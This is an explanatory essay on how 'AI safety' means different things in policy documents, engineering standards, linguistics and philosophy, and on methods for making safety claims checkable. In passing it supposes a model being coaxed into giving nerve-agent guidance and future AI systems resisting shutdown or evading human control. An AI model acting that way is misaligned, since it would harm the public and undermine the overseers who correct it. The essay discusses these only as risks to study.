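# Evaluating safety claims when the word "safety" has no fixed meaning

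## What people mean when they call AI safe

A safety claim is a statement that something is safe, unsafe, or safer than something else. Companies make such claims about their AI models, governments about their policies, engineers about the machines they certify, and campaigners about the firms they want regulated. These claims are hard to compare because the people making them often have different dangers in mind. People use "AI safety" to cover a car that misreads a road sign, a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a hiring program that rejects women, and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

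### Two documents about safe AI

In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for automated systems. Alondra Nelson, who led the work, presented it at the launch in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022). The first principle she gave was that systems should work and be "safe and effective", and the second was that people should be protected from algorithmic discrimination. JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* describes the Blueprint as nonbinding and not US government policy.

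The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, which sets out the first principle in full, calls for testing before release under conditions close to real use, consultation with the communities affected, continued monitoring and independent evaluation. It also calls for risk assessments to focus on "people's rights, opportunities, or access". Most of its examples are everyday harms from ordinary products. Hundreds of hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, but an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. Delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off.

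SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), started from the size of the model. Until 2027 it would have covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's definition of that term has four parts:

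- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The sepsis model fails the Blueprint's principle, because it did not work as promised and its makers had not shown that it did. But SB 1047 would not have restricted it. A hospital prediction tool is almost certainly far below the bill's size threshold, and false alarms on a ward do not count as a critical harm.

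For the opposite case, suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on a very large model. It consults its users, tests the assistant on its intended job, finds equal error rates across demographic groups, and keeps monitoring. With some coaxing, the same underlying model will give usable help with a nerve agent. Under SB 1047 the company could not release it. Under the Blueprint an assessor might well approve it, though a careful one could object because its guidance also covers purposeful misuse. The two documents differ in focus, and an assessor looking for effects on rights, opportunities and access may never test the model on chemistry.

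Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, drew this contrast while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, and concluded that the two documents fundamentally disagree about what safety is. That is right in outline and a bit too neat in detail. Wang reads SB 1047 as a bill about existential risk, up to human extinction, but extinction does not appear in its definition of critical harm. Wang also places discrimination under the Blueprint's idea of safety, while the Blueprint gives it a principle of its own. (The boundary leaks, admittedly. One of the examples under "safe and effective" is a moderation system that silenced Black users who were quoting racist messages in order to criticise them.)

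Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons that reflect the same disagreement. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. It argues that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill held even basic functions to stringent standards whenever a large system performed them. Newsom thought the danger depended largely on how a system was used, whereas the bill's drafters were concerned with what the biggest models could do in anyone's hands.

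### How "safe" works in ordinary language

The word "safe" is ambiguous even outside AI. Fauconnier and Turner (2002), in *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, compare three sentences: the child is safe, the beach is safe, the shovel is safe. A parent who says that the child is safe means that nothing will hurt the child, while a parent who says that the beach is safe means that the beach will not hurt the child. Calling the shovel safe could mean that it has no sharp edges or that the tide will not carry it off. Fauconnier and Turner conclude that "safe" prompts the listener to imagine a danger that suits the noun and the occasion, rather than assigning a property to the thing.

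According to Turner (2020), in *Constructions and creativity*, the listener first combines the actual situation with a general pattern of harm, in which something does damage and someone suffers it. The listener then recognises that this imagined scene is contrary to fact, and compresses the contrast between the two scenes into a single adjective. The speaker supplies only that word, and the listener fills in the source of the danger, the victim and the kind of injury.

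Compounds ending in "safe" have the same grammar whether the thing named is being protected or is the source of danger. "Dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that the fishing crew took measures to avoid harming dolphins, while "shark-safe" swimming means that sharks will not harm the swimmers. *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) points out that a shopper needs to know something about fishing methods to understand the tuna label, and adds that such phrases suit marketing departments.

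The term "AI safety" leaves open what the danger is and who or what needs protection. The AI may be the source of danger, or it may be the thing in danger, when the worry is that someone will steal or tamper with it. The victim may be the user, a bystander, a minority group or everyone alive. This choice matters because protecting one party can put another at risk. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the 2025 proceedings of a Columbia University convening, notes that design choices such as a car's overall size can please its buyers and raise the risk for other road users. A buyer and a pedestrian can therefore reasonably disagree about which car is safe.

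Linguists call a word like "safe" polysemous because it has several related meanings. All of them involve the absence of some harm, so speakers and readers can shift from one to another without noticing. They are much less likely to confuse unrelated words that happen to share a form, such as "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb.

Polysemy also differs from vagueness, which is an unclear boundary within a single meaning. "Tall" is vague because everyone knows it refers to height, but nobody can say at how many centimetres it begins. "Safe" is both vague and polysemous, and the two problems need different solutions. A carmaker that reports one crash per ten million miles has made its claim about crashes precise, but even a more precise crash rate would not show whether a thief can unlock the car with a laptop.

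### The engineering definition

Engineers have had a working definition for decades. The two bodies behind most international technical standards, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish a guide for people who write safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) builds the definition up in steps:

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
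- Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is.
- Tolerable risk is the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".
- Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. On this definition, a safe thing can still hurt people. The guide says the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard.

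Many engineers calculate risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Suppose one machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring a worker, with 10 days of work lost. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 days a year. Another machine has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an accident in which a whole town loses 10,000 days of work. Its expected loss is 0.000001 × 10,000, which is also 0.01 days a year. Many people would accept the first risk and refuse the second. Others would consider the two equally acceptable because the expected losses are equal, and further measurement of the machines would not settle the disagreement.

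The definition therefore contains a value judgement, in the word "unacceptable" or "not tolerable", and ISO/IEC acknowledge this. Their guide lists the values of society, cost effectiveness, suitability for purpose, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable as factors that can determine the tolerable level. It also tells standard writers to review that level when new technology makes an improvement affordable, so a product can stop being safe even though it hasn't changed.

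Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the older wording to AI, defining AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. He considers acceptability a social notion, not a technical one, and says any decision about it has to answer two questions: unacceptable to whom, and given what else? He argues that those who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should help answer them. The definition also requires a judgement about what counts as harm, and much of the dispute over AI safety is about which harms to include. The standard lists harm to health, property and the environment, which leaves out an unfair refusal of a loan because it causes no physical injury or damage.

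### The main senses in AI

A 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop tried to clarify what researchers mean by "safe". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records that there is no single concise definition, and groups the participants' definitions by whether they concern the states a system can get into, its adversaries, or the people who deal with it. Public debate needs a slightly finer division, for example when a hospital offers its patients a chatbot that the maker calls safe.

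The maker may mean that the system is reliable. It gives the right dose even when a patient types badly, and it fails rarely and predictably. This sense is closest to traditional engineering. Workshop participants gave versions of it ranging from a drone not hitting the ceiling to the number of miles a car drives without an accident.

Or the maker may mean that the chatbot treats its user decently, without abuse, sexual content or encouragement to self-harm. AI companies do much of this through content moderation, filtering or refusing certain requests and outputs. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites proposals for safety tests that include hate speech, offensive language and the user's mental health.

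A patients' group that hears a chatbot called safe might take this to mean that it doesn't cause social harm. The group might expect it to serve patients who speak little English as well as it serves others, and to give women advice about heart attacks that is as good as the advice it gives men. Bias is the standard example of social harm, but the term often also covers misinformation, damage to democratic institutions and lost jobs.

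Other listeners will think of catastrophe and hardly care about the hospital. They want to know whether the general model underneath could help someone make a pathogen, or whether a later version could pursue goals of its own and resist being switched off. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers with these worries put much of their effort into alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match human intentions and values, and some of them use "safety" and "alignment" almost interchangeably. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes this usage from an engineering perspective, arguing that meeting its designers' intent is one requirement on a system, and that a system can meet it in full and still hurt somebody.

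Finally, the maker may mean that the chatbot is secure, so no attacker can extract patient records or take control of it. Habli, like most, distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns malicious harm, but many speakers ignore the distinction. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains. In English, "AI security" can refer to cybersecurity or to national security, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

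Formal definitions do not always narrow the term to one of these meanings. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions", and then lists topics under it ranging from robustness on unfamiliar data to threats to human existence. A definition that wide is easy to agree with, but it doesn't help the hospital decide what to ask the maker for.

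### How the senses piled up

Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, use the idea of concept creep to explain how the word "safety" came to cover so much. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. In his account, a concept creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases, and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case. The concept of bullying widened in both ways. In the 1970s researchers used the word for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. Later they dropped these conditions one by one, so that a single unintended act towards an equal could count. They also extended the word to adults in offices, to shunning and to online messages.

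To show that the meaning of "safety" has shifted, Fearnley and Habli start with the engineering definition, which comes from safety science. They chose this field because much AI safety research descends from it or borrows its methods, industrial standards already use its definition, and its practitioners broadly agree on what the word means. The definition centers on death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological trauma, but also includes damage to property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli then compare it with what governments, institutes and researchers now write about safe AI.

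They find two large horizontal expansions in the meaning of "safety", one of which is towards systemic injustice. The discussion paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 included bias and labour market disruption among the harms to assess, and the UK's AI Safety Institute listed systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explicitly asked the government to define safety broadly. In the same year, Nelson, who worked on the Blueprint, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

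The other horizontal move is towards existential risk. Fearnley and Habli quote, among others, the European Network for AI Safety, which describes the field as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI. They count existential risk as a new *kind* of harm because it also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning, which accident investigators did not have to consider. Extinction alone would be a slightly odd example, since it is harm to human health on the largest possible scale.

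The meaning of "safety" has expanded vertically to include milder harms, from trauma down to changes in mood. Researchers now propose to test AI systems for their effects on emotional wellbeing, including anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to the technology, since a system that holds personal conversations with millions of people can do subtle damage that a machine such as a lathe cannot. They are also particularly concerned about vulnerable users, for whom an effect that is mild in most people may be serious.

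The study compares a definition with a selection of quotations. It shows convincingly that present usage is wider than the engineering baseline. It shows much less about when usage widened or whether the same people changed their usage, because Fearnley and Habli did not count how often anyone used "safety" in each sense each year. The baseline was also changing slightly. Habli's earlier paper mentions that system safety had fairly recently begun to include psychological wellbeing.

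Concern about existential risk may have a separate origin. Wang traces it to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and living things, and quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. If that history is right, two traditions developed separately and came to share the label "safety", but to an engineer it would look as if the word's meaning had gradually expanded.

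Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether widening the meaning of "safety" is progress, but they list both benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and an overloaded discipline. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Other critics object to the emphasis on existential risk. They are researchers who want no association with the movements that promote it, such as effective altruism. A vague term also makes it harder to see trade-offs between safety and other goods, and easier to pass off general improvements in a model as safety work.

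The benefits of a broad meaning of "safety" are fuller risk management, which can catch harms that interact, and better safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the UK nuclear industry began writing them more than sixty years ago, and most still deal with physical harm. Fearnley and Habli reason that when "safe" can refer to so many things, whoever writes a safety case comes under pressure to name the harms it covers, explain why they matter and say for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a prediction, and the study has no data on whether it holds. The pressure exists only where a regulator or customer asks which harms are meant. Otherwise, a company can keep calling its system "safe" without specifying them.

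## Whether many meanings make evaluation impossible

An engineer who maintains a bank's chatbots says that today's chatbots are safe, while a researcher who works on the risk of human extinction says they are not. A sceptic might say that the question of who is right has no answer, because "safe" has too many meanings. Three good arguments support that view, and each is partly right.

### The sceptic's case

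The simplest argument that evaluation is impossible is that the different senses of "safety" share no common measure. An engineer counts wrong answers per thousand conversations, a fairness auditor compares error rates between groups of customers, and an extinction researcher estimates the probability of something that has never happened. Many engineers multiply probability by severity, but to put all these harms on one scale that way, someone would first have to decide how many unfairly refused loans are as bad as one death. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues from a safety engineering perspective that because safety depends on context, there is no standard method for assessing "general" safety, and trying to assess it would make the task intractable.

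This argument rules out a single score for how safe a chatbot is overall, but evaluators can still measure how often the bank's chatbot tells customers the wrong balance.

The sceptic can also object that a speaker can change the sense when challenged. Suppose a tester shows that the bank's chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, and the supplier replies that by "safe" it meant polite to customers. When a customer complains of abuse, the supplier says it meant that the answers were accurate. No test result can count against such a claim. Some speakers do this on purpose, and Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) introduces a paper by LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni on the practice. But the supplier can do this only while nobody has written down which sense it meant, because after that, changing the sense amounts to withdrawing the claim.

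### Is safety an essentially contested concept?

The third argument comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who claimed in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some concepts inevitably produce endless disputes about their proper use. People who disagree about whether a picture is an oil painting normally agree on what the phrase means and can examine the paint, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may have different ideas of what art is. Gallie's other examples were democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He held that no general principle can decide which of the rival uses is best. If safety is also such a concept, the engineer and the researcher could argue about it forever without either being mistaken.

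Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no official judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and others on direction or spin, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. Every group of supporters calls its own team "the champions" and tries to convert other people both to its team and to its view of good bowling.

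He set out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. *The word gives credit for a valued achievement.* "Safe" clearly does this in AI, where companies advertise safety and politicians promise it.
2. *The achievement has many parts, although people value it as a whole.* A safe chatbot might have to be accurate, decent to its users, fair, hard to hack and of no help to terrorists.
3. *People can rank the parts differently without absurdity.* The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and SB 1047 ranked them very differently.
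4. *What counts as achieving it changes with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.* Nobody writing safety standards for lathes could have listed emotional dependence on a chatbot.
5. *Each party knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria.* This is true of many people who argue about AI policy. It is less true of an engineer certifying a lathe, who isn't using the word against anybody.
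6. *The rival uses all derive from an original example whose authority every party accepts.* This is doubtful for safety.
7. *Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the original achieved.* Nobody has shown this for safety.

Engineering safety, which Fearnley and Habli took as their baseline, is the obvious candidate for the original example. But if Wang is right that the fear of uncontrollable machines comes from cybernetics, extinction researchers have no particular reason to accept the authority of engineers. Gallie applied this condition generously, though. For democracy he accepted a long, vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and for art he allowed several separate traditions. By that standard, a general tradition of protecting people from their own machines might be enough.

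Fearnley and Habli hope that competition will lead to better safety cases, but this is still only a prediction. Gallie himself wondered whether the contest over "democracy" did more to inflame conflicts than to improve democracy.

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones. A confused term covers two or more concepts that people only need to tell apart. In the skittles example, the teams would be confused if one were trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they thought they were competing. "Safety" as a whole looks closer to a confused term. Accurate answers and human survival are different aims, and somebody who wants both does not have to choose which one to call safety. The narrower concept of *acceptable risk* is a better candidate for a contested concept, since people who share the engineering tradition still disagree about how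 to weigh cost, severity and consent.

Gallie thought people could still argue usefully over a contested concept. He imagined a wavering supporter who watches a superb performance by the fast bowlers and switches to their side. The same performance shakes the friends he leaves behind and makes supporters of more distant teams take notice. In Gallie's view, it has logical force even for people it fails to convert. A safety trial could work in the same way. Suppose novices with a chatbot got much further towards making a pathogen than novices without one. That result might convert a wavering engineer, while her colleagues kept their idea of safety but admitted that they had to answer the result.

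### Taking the word away

The main reply to the sceptic is a procedure for finding out what people disagree about. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) introduces the problem with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

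Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that. Asking both sides to define their terms is the obvious remedy. However, people can often use a word competently without being able to define it, so Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" that doesn't need definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
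2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about. This new disagreement must be part of the original one, and must not itself be verbal.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was wholly verbal, except in rare cases where the language has run out of suitable words.

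If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, the parties stop using that one too. When they argue over a definition, they can give each definition its own label, such as safe₁ and safe₂, and see whether they still disagree about anything.

As an approximation, Chalmers counts a new disagreement as part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the old one too. This test is rather strict for arguments about AI, which usually have several strands, but it helps exclude side issues.

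He also insists that no sentence is inherently verbal, since the same words can produce a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. So one confused conversation doesn't justify dismissing the whole debate about AI safety as semantics.

If the engineer and the researcher had to argue without the words "safe", "unsafe", "dangerous" and "harmless", the engineer might say that chatbots like the bank's rarely give an answer that loses a customer money or harms their health. The researcher might say that nobody knows how to keep a far more capable successor under human control, and that each new release brings such a successor closer. Both statements can be true, so the next step is to ask what each person thinks of the other's statement.

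### What can be left over

The engineer and the researcher may find that they don't disagree. The engineer may share the researcher's worry about future systems, and the researcher may accept that present ones seldom hurt bank customers. The evaluator can then report two findings under two names without having to choose between them. The evaluator still needs to check both statements, because the engineer and the researcher could agree on something false.

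Chalmers points out that agreement can also be merely verbal, and this is easier to miss than a merely verbal dispute. For example, a hospital and its supplier might both sign a document saying that a chatbot is safe, when the supplier means that its answers are accurate and the hospital means that patient records are secure. Chalmers recommends barring the word even when only one person is speaking. An evaluator should do this routinely, since neither side has any reason to complain until something goes wrong.

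Often a question of fact will remain. For example, the researcher may say that people without laboratory training can get working instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot now on sale, and could not have got them otherwise, while the engineer denies it. The evaluator then needs evidence that would differ depending on who is right, such as a trial comparing novices with and without the chatbot. It is worth asking both parties beforehand whether the result would change their minds. If the engineer would call the chatbot safe either way, because she blames misuse on the user, the trial would answer an important question without settling the original dispute.

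Or they may agree on the facts and disagree about values. Suppose both put the chance that the present course of AI development ends in extinction at 1 in 1,000. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives, without counting anyone born later. The engineer believes that medical advances from AI could save more people than that. The researcher believes that no company may take such a risk with people who never agreed to it. They already agree on the number, so a better estimate wouldn't help. (The engineering definition leaves the same question open.)

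An evaluator in this position should report the estimate separately from the threshold and say whose threshold it is. The verdict should be conditional, stating that the risk is acceptable to someone who weighs total lives but not to someone who requires consent. The evaluator can also test each view for consistency, for example by asking whether the engineer would accept the same odds from a nuclear reactor.

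Finally, the two may be arguing over how people should use the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this metalinguistic negotiation. In such a dispute, speakers argue for their preferred use of a word by using it that way, usually without saying so. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili and agree on what it tastes like, but one says it is spicy and the other says it isn't. The word matters because once everybody in the kitchen calls the dish spicy, nobody will add more spice. Another example is a debate on sports radio over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides knew his record, but his place on a list of the century's greatest athletes was at stake.

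AI safety has disputes like this, some of them explicit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They object to a tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and to the idea that it is a branch of safety engineering. Their preferred concept includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They are recommending how to use the phrase, and that choice could well affect who gets grants and jobs.

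An evaluator should first find out whether a dispute of this kind is about how people use the word or how they should use it. Existing usage can be checked in published work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, for example, limits its own account of safety to settings without an attacker, but notes that the *International AI Safety Report* uses the word for the full range of risks from advanced AI. Someone who proposes a definition has to give reasons for it, and Plunkett and Sundell think that some proposals are better than others for a given purpose. A definition of "fruit" that includes tomatoes suits a biology class, while a chef has good reason to prefer one that leaves them out. The chatbot makes the same mistakes under either definition of safety, so settling the dispute provides no evidence about its behavior.

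Only some disputes about safety are negotiations over words. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. One way to check whether a dispute depends on the word is to let the engineer keep safe₁ and the researcher safe₂. If they still disagree about whether the company should release its next model, they disagree about facts or values.

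### Where the test runs out

Restating a claim can lose part of its meaning. A parent who asks whether a toy is safe is asking about sharp edges and choking, but also about dangers they haven't thought of. No list of named harms can assure them about those. This doesn't defeat the method, because Chalmers requires the new sentence to capture only part of the old dispute, and the parties can always look for another sentence. An evaluator can recover some of the lost meaning by also stating how widely the developer searched for harms that nobody had named in advance.

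A more serious difficulty arises with words that can't be explained in simpler terms. Chalmers imagines a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, arguing about which acts are right. If they can't use the word "right", they will argue about what people ought to do. If they can't use "ought" either, they soon have no words left for their disagreement, though intuitively they still disagree. Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes, and suggests that "ought", "conscious" and "exist" can give rise to them, whereas "car" cannot. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against philosophers who deny that there is a privileged point at which restating a dispute in other terms must stop.

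People can replace "safe" with statements about injuries, probabilities and thresholds, so it isn't a bedrock term, but replacing it can lead to terms that are. When the researcher says that nobody ought to impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, an evaluator could bar "ought", "acceptable" and "justified" until both parties had no words left to state their positions. An evaluator who applied the test mechanically would then conclude that the dispute was merely verbal. Yet the engineer would release the next model and the researcher would not, which is a good sign that they still disagree. The evaluator should stop at "ought" and record a disagreement about values.

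The method also needs the parties to cooperate, and people who benefit from a word have reason to refuse. Plunkett and Sundell explain why a party might refuse to restate a dispute even while thinking it worth having. If the word "athlete" brings esteem and money, anyone who gives it up for a neutral paraphrase loses an advantage. They add that paraphrasing is more attractive in a philosophy seminar than at a political rally. A supplier that wins contracts by calling its chatbot safe has a similar reason to keep the word.

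*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI developers have used an altered definition of safety, together with skewed risk tolerances, to promote frameworks that depart from established military standards. An evaluator can examine that charge without the developers' consent by writing down what each definition requires of a weapon system and comparing the failures each would permit.

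Sometimes people can't set the word aside, because an outcome depends on what it means. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel, so somebody has to rule on what "going round" means. A contract that requires a "safe" chatbot creates the same need. The evaluator can report findings in plain words, but a court or the parties will have to decide which findings count.

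### When ambiguity is useful

Sterner (2022), in *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language*, argues that ambiguity does both good and harm in science, depending on what a writer intends and how much context readers have.

Multiple meanings cause harm when the writer has one in mind and the reader lacks the context to identify it. Sterner once wondered why a database of parasites in wild carnivores included no rodents. A colleague explained that "carnivore" there meant the mammal group Carnivora, not any animal that eats meat. The word "function" caused a bigger dispute over the ENCODE project, which catalogued molecular activity across the human genome. In biology, the word can mean an effect that natural selection favoured in the past, or a part's contribution to what the whole organism can do. Critics said that the project had mixed up these meanings when it rejected the view that most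 human DNA is junk.

When readers have enough context, a short ambiguous word saves effort. Sterner also describes cases where a writer intends no single meaning. "Biodiversity" can mean the variety of species or genetic variety, and people who understand it differently can still join the same campaign to protect it. Writers also sometimes stretch a word to create a new meaning, as biologists did when they called a single gene a "living fossil".

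"Safety" has all these uses. Technicians who ask whether it is safe to enter a robot's cage understand each other. A summit on AI safety can bring together people who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction, when a more exact title might have attracted only half of them. Calling emotional dependence on a chatbot a safety problem stretched the word, perhaps usefully. But a purchasing contract has to work for a nurse, a lawyer and a security officer, who have different backgrounds and may each be sure of a different meaning. Sterner expects this problem to grow as a field becomes larger or more varied, because its members share less background knowledge and have to invest in training or use more specific terms.

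He measures ambiguity by the reader's uncertainty, using the information theory formula H = −Σ P(m) log P(m), where P(m) is the probability that the word has the meaning m. If a reader considers four senses of "safe" equally likely, H is 2 bits (with logarithms to base 2). If the context makes one sense 97% likely and leaves 1% for each of the others, H falls to about 0.24 bits. The word has four meanings in both cases, so the number of meanings in the dictionary is a poor guide to how hard a claim is to judge. However, H doesn't measure whether the reader has the right meaning. It is zero for a reader who is certain of the wrong one, like the hospital that signed for a "safe" chatbot.

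Making Science Public's *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* (2026) takes Sterner's paper, among others, as evidence that rushing to settle on one meaning is a mistake. The same post describes work by Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour on "ambiguity collapse", in which a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the discussion that people would normally have. Evaluators who have a model sort thousands of chatbot answers into safe and unsafe may therefore end up with precise figures for a sense of "safe" that nobody chose.

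### How much polysemy blocks

An evaluator told only that today's chatbots are safe should not call the claim true or false, because "safe" has many meanings. Usually, though, the speaker or the context can supply the missing details, and the evaluator can then judge the claim.

Ambiguity limits evaluation more when nobody can establish which sense of "safety" applies. If a supplier won't explain what it meant by calling its chatbot safe, and its documents don't settle the matter, an evaluator can still test the chatbot for accuracy, fairness and security. The results will show what the chatbot does, but not whether the supplier's claim was true. A buyer should then rely on the results and give the claim no weight.

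Multiple meanings also prevent a verdict when someone wants one answer covering several senses of "safe" but won't say how to weigh them. For example, a procurement form might have a single box for "safe" when the chatbot is accurate but leaks patient records. Evaluators can't fill in the box, however much they test, until somebody decides how serious a leak must be to outweigh accurate answers, or makes security a separate requirement.

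Missing evidence and conflicting values can also prevent a verdict, but they would do so even if "safe" had only one meaning. The engineer and the researcher could agree on every definition and still not know whether a novice can make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, or still disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is worth taking.

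## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

Barring the word "safe", as Chalmers recommends, shows whether two people disagree. An evaluator who has a single claim to check, such as "this model is safe", also needs to know which details are missing. A completed claim answers six questions:

1. What does the speaker call safe: a model, a product in use, a company, or the course that society is on?
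2. From which harm?
3. For whom?
4. Under which conditions?
5. By which standard: no risk, tolerable risk, or less risk than a named alternative?
6. Over what period?

Each answer changes what evidence would count for or against the claim. A dispute over open-weight models from the second half of 2026 shows how. Anyone can download, run and modify these models, whereas developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access.

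Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports how Mistral, a French developer that publishes open-weight models, responded in July to a failing grade in the AI Safety Index. Mistral said that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned of the risk of a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

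In October the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released model solved 81%.

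In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen consider this use a threat to national security.

Mistral presents open models as the safer choice, Moonshot presents its own as safe enough to publish, and the chairmen present Chinese open models as dangerous.

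### What does the speaker call safe?

A model is a file of trained parameters. A product, or system, is the model plus everything around it, such as filters, account checks, monitoring and staff. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most safety questions have no answer until somebody specifies the setting in which people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, or fraud by email. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model writing the text has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.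 They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in every setting because they are wrong whatever anyone does with them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cullen is writing about where developers should intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone. A developer could make a useful change to a model and still be unable to promise that it won't harm people.

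Ng (2025) argues in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it for something. But he accepts that a badly built aeroplane is unsafe even with a skilled pilot. A language model can do harm because of how someone uses it, as when it drafts an email for a fraudster, or because of its own faults, as when it gives a careful nurse the wrong dose.

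*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" safety for the assessment of a system in its context of use, and "upstream" safety for what a general model can do in any context, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Upstream evidence matters more for open-weight models, because the developer releases only the model and whoever downloads it decides whether to add safeguards.

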